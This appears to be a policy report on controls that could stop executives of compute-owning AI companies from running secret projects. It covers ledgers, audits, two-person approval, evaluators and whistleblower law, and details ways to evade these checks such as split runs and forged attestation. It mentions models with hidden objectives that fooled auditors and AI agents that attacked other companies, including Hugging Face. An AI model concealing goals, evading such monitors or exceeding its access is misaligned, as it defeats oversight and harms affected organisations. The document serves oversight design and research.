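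The accord's main weakness is that no regulator can enforce it. A company that hired a friendly auditor, or none, would face no fine under it. The company might still be sued if it falsely told shareholders that it had set up these controls, since US securities law forbids misleading statements about important facts.

Alphabet could easily act on its promise by sending the auditors' reports to its existing Risk and Compliance Committee. But it created that committee a year before the accord, so its existence is not evidence of a change. Better evidence would be a named auditor, published terms of reference, and a rule that the auditor may examine internal projects without the chief executive's permission. Meta would need these too, along with directors willing to ask Zuckerberg about his own use of the company's models.

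### Can employees safely report an executive?

California's SB 53 protects some employees who warn that a company's work poses a catastrophic danger or that the company has violated the law. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager above them, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee sues and shows that retaliation contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

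SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A data center engineer who noticed an unexplained workload would probably not qualify. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees if they report a suspected violation of SB 53, but not if they report a danger that breaks no law. The legislature removed contractors from SB 53's protection before passing the bill.

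The law requires large developers to give the covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person. A risk analyst's report about Zuckerberg should therefore reach Meta's other directors, which Meta's own procedure does not guarantee. But they might not receive it for three months, and the rule does not stop any of them from warning him.

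| Place | Who is protected? | Is a report about an executive protected? |
|---|---|---|
| California | risk staff under SB 53; other employees under general law | yes, if it concerns a catastrophic danger or a violation of law |
| Illinois | risk staff under SB 315; other employees under the state's Whistleblower Act | yes, on similar conditions |
| New York | employees, former employees and some contractors, under general labor law | yes, if it concerns a violation of law or a serious danger to the public |
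| EU | workers, contractors and shareholders, among others | yes, if it concerns a breach of the AI Act or other covered EU law |

Illinois copied most of California's provisions. It also amended its Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for good-faith reports of violations (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on the state's general labor law, which covers more kinds of workers than California's SB 53 does. The EU's whistleblower protections have applied to reports about the AI Act since August 2026. They would not cover many of Google DeepMind's staff, who work in London and rely on British law.

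The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report suspected shareholder fraud, which might include a chief executive secretly diverting billions of dollars' worth of compute to a private project. To be protected, the employee would need to reasonably believe that the diversion was fraud, which could be hard without knowing what the project was for.

Employees who talk to journalists have much less protection. SB 53 and SB 315 do not protect employees who report to the press. Yet the public learned from the press about the security tests in which Google's and Meta's models broke into other companies. EU law sometimes protects public disclosures, for example when an employee has already reported a problem to the authorities and they failed to act.

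A company's own safety framework can widen this protection. SB 53 requires large developers in California to follow the frameworks they publish. If Google's framework required a log of every large internal workload and a second person's approval for each, an executive who ran a secret project would make the company break the law. A data center engineer could then report the missing log entry to the attorney general under California's general whistleblower law, without proving what the executive intended. But the company can later remove such a rule, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

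## Which internal controls could do an outside owner's job?

A developer that owns its compute could have its own staff do the four jobs of an outside owner: securing, record keeping, verifying and enforcing. But those staff would work for the executives they had to check. Each control therefore needs at least one person whom the chief executive cannot overrule or dismiss alone, such as an officer whom only the independent directors can remove.

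| Outside owner's role | Control inside one company | Who would run it |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | custody of the model weights, so that no executive can unlock them alone | security officers in two departments |
| Record keeper | a complete ledger of compute use, with a copy that management cannot change | data center staff, with an outside custodian for the copy |
| Verifier | internal audit of the ledger and of the work behind it | a chief auditor who reports to independent directors |
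| Enforcer | approval of every large run by two people in separate reporting lines | a research executive and a "compute controller" from outside the lab |

The controls depend on each other. Two-person approval achieves little if nobody would notice a run that started without it, and a ledger achieves little if nobody checks whether its entries are true.

### A secret run on 4 percent of the chips

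Suppose an executive secretly orders a training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a company with 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Google owned at the end of 2025. The formula that estimates compute from billing data also gives the number of chips the run needs. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the precision commonly used for training. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, but it assumes a shortcut that large training runs rarely use.) If the chips achieve 34 percent of their peak 16-bit speed for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, the run needs

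5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.34 × 7.776 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 190,000 H100s

or about 4 percent of the company's chips.

By this method, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need about 38,000 H100s. Heim and colleagues estimated 60,000, also assuming 90 days at 34 percent of peak speed, which implies that each chip has a peak speed of only about 630 trillion operations per second. Scaling their estimate up to the larger run gives 300,000 chips, or 6 percent of the total.

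On either count, the run would leave traces in records that companies keep for ordinary reasons. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have published research on how they analyze such data to manage their data centers. The last column of the table is an inference from each record's purpose.

| Record | What the run would add | Who probably reads it now |
|---|---|---|
| Chip assignments | 190,000 chips reserved for 90 days | staff who schedule jobs |
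| Activity counters on the chips | heavy, nearly constant activity | engineers looking for wasted capacity |
| Network traffic | regular exchanges among the same machines, and little with the internet | network engineers |
| Electricity use | about 240 megawatts before cooling | facility managers and the utility |
| Hardware faults | dozens of interruptions a day | repair technicians |

The electricity figure assumes Nvidia's maximum rating of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s. The fault estimate is based on Meta's report of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s. At the same rate, 190,000 chips would produce about 90 interruptions a day, so a secret run would need a sizable team to keep it going.

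None of the people in the last column has an obvious reason to ask whether the run is legitimate. Someone who schedules jobs sees a project name and a priority, and a facility manager sees a busy building, which the company wants.

A large company can also overlook the run because it uses only 4 percent of the company's compute. A company that doubles its compute every year adds that much in about three weeks, so the run might look like new machines coming into service. At a company with 500,000 chips, the same run would take 38 percent of them, and other teams would probably ask why their work had stopped.

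The run is even easier to overlook because nobody bills the company for the chips. Anthropic initially agreed to pay SpaceX at most about $5,700 a month for each chip. At that price, a lab that rented 190,000 chips for three months would owe about $3.2 billion, and its finance department would have to approve the payment. An integrated company already owns the chips, so the run's most visible new cost might be about $30 million for electricity, at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour.

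But no more than 26 runs of this size could fit on the company's chips at once, so an auditor could examine every one of them. The company should therefore set its threshold for extra scrutiny as a fixed amount of compute. A threshold of 5 percent of all its chips would miss this run and would let through bigger runs as the company grew.

### A ledger that has to balance

A compute ledger would account for every chip the company owns, in much the same way that a bank's books account for its money. The unit could be the chip-hour, one chip available for one hour:

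chip-hours owned = hours used by named projects + idle hours + hours under repair + unexplained hours

Five million chips provide 10.8 billion chip-hours in 90 days, and the secret run would use about 410 million of them. If the company allowed up to 5 percent of chip-hours to go unexplained, the entire run could fit within that allowance. If it allowed only 0.5 percent, the largest run that could fit would use about 25,000 chips for the 90 days.

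Staff could fill in the ledger from the scheduler's records and check it against the chips' activity counters. If the ledger listed a cluster as idle but its chips were busy, someone would be running unrecorded work on it. Staff could also check power readings, since a busy machine draws far more power than an idle one, though power use does not rise in exact proportion to the work. According to Heim and colleagues, researchers have trained software to identify types of computing work from power draw alone.

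An executive might divide the run into ten jobs of 19,000 chips and charge each to a different team, much as bank customers split a large payment into small ones to avoid a report to the regulator. The ledger should therefore total the compute each person orders, and auditors should look for separate jobs whose machines constantly exchange data with one another.

Someone who controlled the ledger could still rewrite it later. A common defense is to give each entry a short digital fingerprint calculated from that entry and the fingerprint before it:

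new fingerprint = H(previous fingerprint, new entry)

H is a hash function, a calculation whose output, or fingerprint, changes unpredictably if anyone alters the input. If the company sent the latest fingerprint to an outside custodian every day, a later change to an old entry would make the ledger's fingerprints differ from the custodian's copies. The custodian would learn nothing about the company's projects from the fingerprints. The custodian should also hold an encrypted copy of the whole ledger, in case management deleted the original, and two independent directors should hold the keys.

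Forethought would go further and share information about who uses a company's AI systems, for what, and with how much compute. For the most sensitive uses, such as AI research, it proposes publishing a redacted version and giving the details to trusted recipients, who could include independent auditors, government officials, legislators from all the major parties, and many of the company's employees. A chief executive would have trouble pressuring so many people into silence, but some of them might lack the expertise to tell a suspicious project from a normal one.

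### Custody of the model

Forethought considers senior executives the most serious threat to a model's security, because they may already have broad permissions or be able to demand them. Most security systems aim to keep out strangers and restrict junior staff, but Forethought wants security that also protects the model from the most senior people in the company.

The most dangerous version of a model is often one without guardrails, which does not refuse harmful requests. Developers use such versions to test what a model can do. A company could encrypt the weights, require two people to unlock them, and let staff use the model only through an interface that logs every request. It could also make a version without guardrails only for a particular test and delete it afterward.

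A hidden loyalty requires different precautions, since an executive would add it during the model's development. Forethought suggests dividing that work among several teams. One team would write the rules for the model's behavior, another would turn them into training data, and a third would train the model. Several people would review all the code. Staff would take a fingerprint of the finished weights and check regularly that the weights still matched it.

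Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, is a weak point because researchers do it all the time for legitimate reasons, but it can also remove a model's guardrails or add a loyalty. Forethought suggests logging all fine-tuning and testing models afterward, but acknowledges that whoever did the fine-tuning might fool the tests.

Auditors with enough access could look for a hidden loyalty in the finished model. In a 2025 experiment that Forethought cites, researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. So if outside auditors can only chat with a model, their failure to find a hidden loyalty is weak evidence that it has none.

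The model can be part of the defense. Forethought recommends training AI systems to refuse to help anyone evade the company's security or insert a hidden loyalty, and to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. Systems inside a company should also refuse to help executives undermine the board's oversight. But a refusal rule that is too broad would obstruct honest safety research, which sometimes requires building a deceptive model on purpose. Forethought recommends allowing such work, logging it, and later comparing it with the person's official duties. A team of testers should try to break all these protections under realistic conditions.

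Forethought admits that a determined chief executive could remove many of the safeguards. Its researchers still expect the safeguards to help, partly because many people would misuse AI only if an easy opportunity arose. Removing a safeguard also takes effort and may alert colleagues who benefit from it. This argument is more convincing for a leader who drifts into misuse than for one who has planned it for years.

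### Internal audit and the three lines

A secret run could appear in the compute ledger under a false description, such as routine training for the company's next model, and the totals would still balance. Somebody has to compare the description with the actual work. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes giving this kind of task to a team that tests whether a company's risk management and controls work. The team reports to the board, usually through its audit committee, and is organizationally independent of senior management.

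Schuett relies on the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk. Most listed companies use it, and it is especially popular in finance. The last column applies it to compute.

| Line | General role | At an integrated developer |
|---|---|---|
| First | does the company's main work and manages its risks | researchers who order runs and engineers who operate data centers |
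| Second | supports, monitors and challenges the first line | security, safety and compliance staff, and the compute controller |
| Third | gives the board an independent opinion on the other two | internal audit |

The safety councils and review officers at Google and Meta mostly belong to the second line, because they work for management. They can challenge a project, but their careers depend on the executives. An internal auditor could also receive warnings from employees who do not trust their managers.

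Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These studies do not prove that auditing caused the improvement, because well-run companies may also spend more on auditors. He also acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on whether individual auditors can recognize a bad practice.

Internal auditors can expose a senior executive, as they did at WorldCom, an American telecommunications company. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, its head of internal audit, found that the company had recorded ordinary expenses as investments. The chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, asked her to postpone the audit, but she went to the head of the board's audit committee instead. The board dismissed Sullivan, and WorldCom disclosed $3.8 billion in false accounting. But the fraud had already lasted more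 than a year, and the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had resigned two months before the disclosure. Unlike Zuckerberg at Meta, Ebbers did not have a majority of the votes, so he could not have replaced the directors on his own.

### What the auditors would examine, and how often

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. The ledger mainly needs a systems audit, which tests whether controls such as logs and access restrictions work in daily use. Conventional IT auditors have many of the necessary skills. But a systems audit cannot determine whether a run should have gone ahead, so the auditors would also need to see who approved it and why.

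An audit that looked only at governance documents could be badly wrong. Equifax, an American credit bureau, had risk registers and incident-response procedures before hackers broke into its systems in 2017, but investigators found that it had left known weaknesses unrepaired. Similarly, a compute policy might require two signatures for every large run while engineers routinely started runs without them.

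Companies typically audit their high-risk areas once a year, which is too rarely to catch a 90-day run. Gomez and colleagues also describe rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks, but an eight-week review would finish before the run did only if it started within the first 34 days. Continuous auditing, in which software compares the ledger with the machines every day and flags differences, may be the best option for compute. It costs more to set up, and the company would also have to protect the auditing software from the executives.

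The company must also decide who does the auditing. Its own employees can review secret material without it leaving the company, but the public may not trust them. An outside firm looks more independent but knows less about the company, and it may hesitate to criticize a client that also buys its consulting services. Gomez and colleagues favor having a permanent chief auditor who brings in outside specialists for particular questions. An auditor who came from the lab should wait before reviewing controls they helped design.

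A mixed arrangement can still leave outsiders dependent on the company's own account. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions and did not inspect most of the underlying evidence. This approach protects secrets and may be good enough when the concern is a misbehaving model. But at least one auditor has to see the original records if the concern is an executive who can influence the answers.

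Developers had made little progress on such audits by the end of 2025. Gomez and colleagues found that outside checks mostly covered particular model abilities and security certificates, and they found little evidence of checks on companies' governance or organizational controls as a whole.

### Two people to start a run, one to stop it

Any run above the limit should need approval from both the research executive who wants it and a compute controller who works outside the lab. At most companies, both would ultimately report to the chief executive, who could order them to sign. The independent directors should therefore appoint the controller and set the controller's pay, and only they should be able to dismiss the controller. The chief auditor should not take this job, because auditors cannot impartially review their own decisions.

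The scheduling software should block any large run that lacks both approvals. Otherwise an executive could tell an engineer to start one without them. The engineers who maintain the scheduler could disable this rule, so any change to that part of the software should also need two people.

Stopping a run should be easier than starting one. The controller and the chief auditor should each be able to pause a run on their own if they suspect it differs from its description. The independent directors could then decide within a day or two whether it may continue. A mistaken pause would cost money, but the team could save its progress and resume, while a finished model that an executive has already used for months is hard to take back.

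The rule also has to cover the use of finished models, since an executive might not need to train a new one. Forethought recommends that projects using more compute require more approvals and deeper review, and that no small group of executives have much more compute for AI research than other teams. The controller could enforce this by limiting the total chip-hours that any person or team can use on internal projects without a second approval.

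Requiring a controller to approve requests can fail if the controller conspires with the requester or approves everything out of habit. If only requests above a high limit needed approval, the controller would see just a few a week and have time to question each one. The auditor could also occasionally submit a false request to see whether the controller notices.

### Proving facts about a run without exposing it

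Auditors may need facts about a run that the lab does not want to show them in full. Confidential computing could provide some of those facts, using the sealed area in Nvidia's H100 and some processors from AMD and Intel. Even the machine's operator cannot normally read what is inside. In a typical system, a proof takes three steps:

1. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the code inside the sealed area.
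2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The auditor uses the manufacturer's public records to check the signature, and compares the fingerprint with that of code the auditor has already approved.

If the approved code counts operations, the auditor can rely on the total. The controller could require such a proof before approving the next stage of a run.

Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that proofs about training were less advanced than proofs about finished models. One method for checking training data still required the developer to show sensitive data to the checker. Even a perfect proof covers only the chips that produce it. An auditor with valid proofs for 96 percent of the chips would know nothing about a secret run on the other 4 percent, so confidential computing cannot replace the ledger.

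An integrated developer also has more opportunity to cheat than an ordinary cloud customer, because it physically possesses the machines. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that allows someone with physical access to a server to extract keys from certain Intel processors and forge proofs. If Google used its own TPUs for such proofs, the company under examination would have designed the chip that produced them, so an outside organization would need to control the keys.

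The same technology could help an executive hide a project, because the data center's engineers could not see inside the sealed area. A company that adopted it would need a rule that the auditor must approve the code of any large workload before it runs sealed.

### Separate managers under the same owner

Functional separation would put the data centers and the AI lab under different managers, with separate records and rules, but one company would still own both. The lab would order compute from the data center unit on written terms, as an outside customer does, and the unit could refuse an order that broke them. Bonuses for the unit's managers should not depend on the lab's success. Heim and colleagues favor rules that would make compute providers sufficiently independent of the labs they supply, and note that many industries restrict how the owner of a platform may compete on it.

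The Alibaba firewall that caught the ROME agent worked somewhat like an outside owner's check. Google could build a similar control on the billing and metering systems of its cloud business, while Meta would have less existing infrastructure to build on.

Banks have long used a smaller version of this idea, called segregation of duties. The traders who commit a bank's money are not supposed to confirm and record the trades as well. Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson lost more than £800 million in Singapore, where he was in charge of both jobs and could hide his losses in the records. Internal auditors had warned about this in 1994 and recommended dividing the work, but management did not do so in time.

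Société Générale, a French bank, did separate the jobs but still lost €4.9 billion in 2008 through the hidden trades of Jérôme Kerviel. He had worked in a department that processed and checked trades, so he knew what its staff looked for. The bank's inquiry found more than 70 alerts that staff had failed to pursue properly. A derivatives exchange had asked the bank about his trades two months earlier, but the bank's answers did not expose him.

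Barings shows the danger of giving one person both jobs, and Société Générale shows that separate staff help only if they keep asking questions when an answer makes no sense. Neither case tests the control against a chief executive, since both men were traders with several layers of managers above them. Famous failures are also poor evidence of how often the separation works, because the frauds it prevents rarely make the news.

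Electric utilities are a closer comparison, because a utility may own both the transmission grid and a business that sells power over it, much as Google owns both data centers and a lab. In 1996 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered utilities to separate the staff who ran the grid from those who traded wholesale power. The traders had to use the grid on the same terms as competitors and get information about it from the same public system.

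The separation opened the grid to competitors, but utilities still had a reason to favor their own traders. By the end of 1999 the commission had concluded that utilities still had opportunities to treat competitors unfairly, and it encouraged them to hand control of their grids to independent regional operators. The European Commission reached a similar conclusion about European energy companies in 2007. A 2009 EU law required countries to choose among separate ownership, an independent grid operator, and common ownership under much stricter rules.

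Regulators designed functional separation rules in the power industry to protect competitors, who had money at stake and complained when a utility treated them badly. A leader's secret AI project might have no victim who could complain until very late, so functional separation at Google or Meta would depend more on audits. It would probably work better against the head of a lab, who would have to deal with another department, than against a chief executive who could appoint the heads of both.

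### Cost, delay and leaks

The direct cost of these controls is small compared with the cost of compute. Employing 50 auditors at $500,000 each would cost a company $25 million a year, while 190,000 chips cost about $36 million a day at the price Anthropic first agreed to pay SpaceX.

Delay could cost more than the auditors, because waiting a day for a signature would waste up to $36 million if the run's chips stood idle. The lab can avoid most of this cost by requesting approval while it prepares the data and code, and other teams can use the chips meanwhile. Most of the auditing can happen while a run continues. Gomez and colleagues expect systems audits to disrupt developers less than audits of models, which can hold up a release.

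Small delays still add up, and a lab that is falling behind a competitor will be tempted to drop any control that slows it down. For this reason, Forethought recommends developing efficient controls early. If a security rule barely affects researchers' work, an executive will find it harder to claim that competition forces the company to drop it.

Leaks are a more serious objection, since every additional person who can see a company's secrets might steal them, as Linwei Ding did at Google. Requiring two people to unlock the weights reduces this risk, because fewer people can copy them alone. The ledger contains no weights, but a competitor who read it could learn the size of the company's next model and roughly when to expect it. Auditors who examine code and training data create the greatest risk.

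As precautions, Gomez and colleagues suggest that the company could give most auditors only summaries and let a few see the original material. Those few could work in a secure room that no files may leave, and their access could expire when the audit ends.

An executive with something to hide could cite the risk of leaks to keep auditors away from a project. The company can protect real secrets without giving him that excuse by letting auditors examine any run but restricting what they may copy or take with them.

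## What could bind the person who controls both the compute and the lab?

The common weakness of internal controls is that whoever appoints the controllers can usually dismiss them. If independent directors appoint the compute controller, a chief executive can't dismiss the controller directly. But Zuckerberg can replace Meta's directors by himself, and Page and Brin can replace Alphabet's if they agree, so a lasting constraint on these three men has to come from people they can't replace.

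### Safeguards that one person can't remove

Forethought points out that a leader can't remove every safeguard alone, because removing some of them requires another party's consent. For example, if a government buys AI under terms that limit its use, neither side can change those terms alone. Forethought also wants such contracts to let each side veto especially dangerous projects. A chief executive can't abolish government oversight of the company. Other safeguards, such as sharing information about compute, benefit powerful people who might join forces to keep them.

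Forethought adds that leaders have a reason to agree on limits now, while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. That argument is weaker for someone who already controls millions of chips, because he can guess that he might be that person.

A developer can withdraw its own safety pledge, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had promised since 2023 to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model. Under version 3.0, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

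Anthropic's rules required its board to approve changes to the policy, so no single person could officially withdraw the pledge, but everyone whose approval mattered belonged to the company. Outsiders noticed the change immediately but could do nothing, because Anthropic had made the promise to the public and no one had a contract to enforce. The pledge was also hard to keep because a pause would have let competitors get ahead. The case supports Forethought's distinction between safeguards that need another party's consent and those that don't. It also shows that publicity protects a safeguard only if someone who notices its removal can respond.

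The table compares a pledge of this kind with stronger constraints. The times are rough estimates.

| Constraint | Who can remove it? | How quickly? | Who would notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | the company | immediately | anyone who reads the new policy |
| Evaluators working inside the company | the company, by ending the agreement | days to months | the evaluators, who could tell the public |
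| Auditors with a legal right of access | lawmakers; the company may be able to replace a particular auditor | years for the law, up to a year for the auditor | regulators, shareholders and the auditor |
| Legal limit on extra votes per share | lawmakers or regulators | probably years | investors and the press |
| Staff who refuse or report | managers, by dismissing or automating them | days for one person, years for a workforce | colleagues, if enough remain |
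| Separate compute owner | the lab, by building its own data centers; or both firms, by merging | years | competition authorities and investors |

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, seven months after withdrawing its pledge to pause, Anthropic made another voluntary commitment. Amodei promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access," as quoted in The Tribune's *Direction is correct*. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its safety measures, report on incidents, and assess models during training. Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) reports that they would have desks, badges and company laptops, and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control.

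Amodei took bank supervision as his model, in which government examiners work inside large banks. But Anthropic hires its own evaluators, whereas a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiner.

In October Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, the research organization that had earlier reviewed its risk reports. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

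Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, and gave information about compute as an example of commercially sensitive material. It wants evaluators to study such material and publish their conclusions. METR could therefore be well placed to ask about an unexplained training run, though its main task is to assess risks from models.

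Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI on the day Amodei made his, but OpenAI's first agreements, announced on November 16, were narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four organizations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the assessment team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at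 all* (2026). These rules could protect secrets, but they make it harder for an employee to privately warn an assessor about an executive.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic had also acknowledged the lack of standards and added that nobody had settled how to fund independent evaluation.

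What the evaluators assess matters as much as what access they have. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Apollo is studying whether models might secretly work against their developers' intentions. A model with a hidden loyalty ordered by an executive would be doing what one of its developers intended, so Apollo might need to ask a different question to find it. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and a leader's private model would be one of those.

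Evaluators also need enough time. Mother Jones reported that two METR employees and another researcher spent six days on site investigating the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Three people would struggle even more to review all the internal work at Google.

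### Did the integrated developers follow?

Google, Meta and SpaceX expressed support in September without matching Anthropic's commitment. According to Infobae, Demis Hassabis wrote that Amodei's essay pointed in the right direction, but he did not promise to let evaluators into Google DeepMind. Musk wrote only that Amodei was right. Zuckerberg called independent evaluators "industry best practice," but The Straits Times' *Meta’s Zuckerberg favours evaluators over slowdown for AI* reports no promise to give them employee-level access.

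Anthropic and OpenAI, the first two companies to begin such programs after Amodei's essay, both rent most of their compute, so the new evaluators have gone first to developers that already have outside compute owners. The White House accord commits the developers that own their compute to outside auditors, but it is not legally binding.

Hassabis preferred an industry standards body, which he had proposed in July. He compared it to FINRA, the organization that oversees American stockbrokers. Industry would pay for the body and the federal government would supervise it. Developers would submit their most capable models up to 30 days before launch for tests of cyber and biological risks, attempts to get around safeguards, and signs of deception. The tests would be voluntary at first and later required for selling a model in the United States.

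Google couldn't dismiss such a body the way a company can end an evaluator's contract. But tests before a launch would miss a model that Google's leaders never intended to sell, so the body would also need authority over internal use.

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have the same access as a company's most trusted staff, private conversations with employees, and a direct line to the board. They also want evaluators to keep their funding after an unflattering report and to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits by the company. Meta's directors owe their seats to Zuckerberg, so the right to publish might be more useful to evaluators there than a direct line to the board.

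### Auditors with a legal right of access

A legal right of access would stop a company from ending an investigation by ending the investigators' contract. Britain's Companies Act 2006 gives financial auditors access to a company's accounting records at all times and lets them demand explanations from its staff. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly misleads them commits a crime. A similar law for AI could cover the compute ledger, the code of large workloads, and the records of who approved them.

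How an auditor can be dismissed also matters. Shareholders of a British company can remove its auditor by a simple majority, though the auditor can first send them a written response. A controlling shareholder, such as Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, could win such a vote alone. An AI auditor would be better protected if a regulator had to approve the dismissal, or if the company could not choose its auditor.

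Anthropic has proposed draft rules that would require large developers to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, The Decoder reported. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from looking for the most lenient one. An Illinois law requires annual audits starting in 2028, but it lets the developer choose the auditor.

Giving auditors access does not ensure that anyone acts on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had identified many of its problems, and 31 of their findings were still open, but they had not forced the bank to fix the problems in time. The Federal Reserve later concluded that they had moved too slowly. An AI auditor who found an unexplained workload would need the power to pause it, or a regulator who could pause it within days.

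Prosecutors don't need the company's consent either. In November, California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on these claims yet. However, the suit followed an attack that the victim had made public, and a leader's private project might stay hidden for much longer.

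### How far would voting rights have to change?

Lawmakers could limit how many votes a founder's shares carry. The table applies such limits to the votes at the 2026 annual meetings. It assumes that all of Alphabet's Class B shares were voted and that each founder's votes came from Class B shares.

| Votes per Class B share | Page and Brin together | Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| 10, as now | 58% | 66% |
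| 5 | 43% | 49% |
| 1 | 14% | 16% |

Halving the votes on each high-vote share would end both majorities, but Zuckerberg could still win with fewer than 2 percent of the other votes. If every share had one vote, the other shareholders could easily outvote him, and directors who dismissed him could expect to keep their jobs if those shareholders agreed with the decision.

Shareholders can't make this change without the founders, who have enough votes to defeat it. Governments have shown little interest in forcing it. In 1988 the US securities regulator adopted a rule against reducing existing shareholders' voting rights, but a court struck it down in 1990. Stock exchanges later adopted a similar rule, which still lets a company sell shares with unequal votes when it first goes public. Britain dropped a time limit on founders' extra votes when it relaxed its listing rules in 2024. It competes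 with other countries for new listings, so it has a reason not to restore the limit alone.

Equal voting would help the board act against a leader, but it would not give directors information about compute. Many shareholders might also tolerate a secret project that promised large profits. This reform would be most useful alongside an auditor who could tell directors how the company was using its compute.

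### Staff who refuse or report

Employees with no formal power can still stop a project if the company needs their work. Google let its Project Maven contract expire after the 2018 protests, but the employees who opposed its Pentagon agreement in 2026 failed to stop it. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner recalls that senior managers insisted Google would not give in, and that it then quietly signed.

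Employees may also protect a leader. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive in 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Some may have doubted the board's reasons, and others had shares that would lose value if OpenAI collapsed. Their threat helped Altman prevail over the board that was supposed to supervise him.

Reporting carries risks. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, who leaves open whether the firings were justified, the stated reason was how the researchers had shared information with outsiders. Even justified firings might make other employees more cautious about talking to an evaluator.

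Automation could make employees' ability to refuse a much weaker check than it is now. More than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. If AI agents write the code, start the training runs and fix the failures, a leader depends on fewer people who could refuse.

A simple formula shows why the size of the team matters. Suppose each person who understands a project has the same chance *q* of reporting it, and each decides independently. With *n* such people, the chance of at least one report is

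1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each person on a team has a 2 percent chance of reporting the leader, a team of 100 has an 87 percent chance of producing at least one report. The chance is 18 percent for a team of 10 and 6 percent for a team of three. The 2 percent is invented, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently, though real colleagues influence one another. A leader who kept only three people would also choose them for their loyalty, so the chance that any of them reports him may be below 6 percent.

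A secret run on 190,000 chips would still need technicians to replace broken parts. But technicians can repair a server without knowing what it runs, and an AI agent could decide which part to replace. The people still needed might know no more about the project's purpose than an outside compute owner does.

Staff would also lose bargaining power if AI systems could do their work, because a threat to resign would worry the company much less. Forethought describes a chief executive who replaces employees with obedient AI systems, then orders those systems to make the next generation loyal to him without any other human knowing.

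Forethought wants human teams to keep dividing model development among themselves even after a company could automate all of it. This would slow the company down, so a leader could object on commercial grounds. A law requiring named people to approve each stage would be harder to abandon, but those people would also need time and expertise to understand what the AI systems had done.

### The case for separating clouds from labs

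Structural separation would put the compute and the lab under different owners. In *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Asad Ramzanali argues that Congress should make Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell or spin off their cloud businesses, which together have 62 percent of cloud revenue. The same company could then no longer run both the computing infrastructure and the AI models and applications that depend on it.

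Ramzanali's argument is about competition. A cloud company that also sells AI can favor its own products and decide which of its customers' products succeed. Fees for moving data out also make it expensive for customers to leave. He compares the cloud to a utility and points out that American law has separated railroads from coal mines and banks from commerce.

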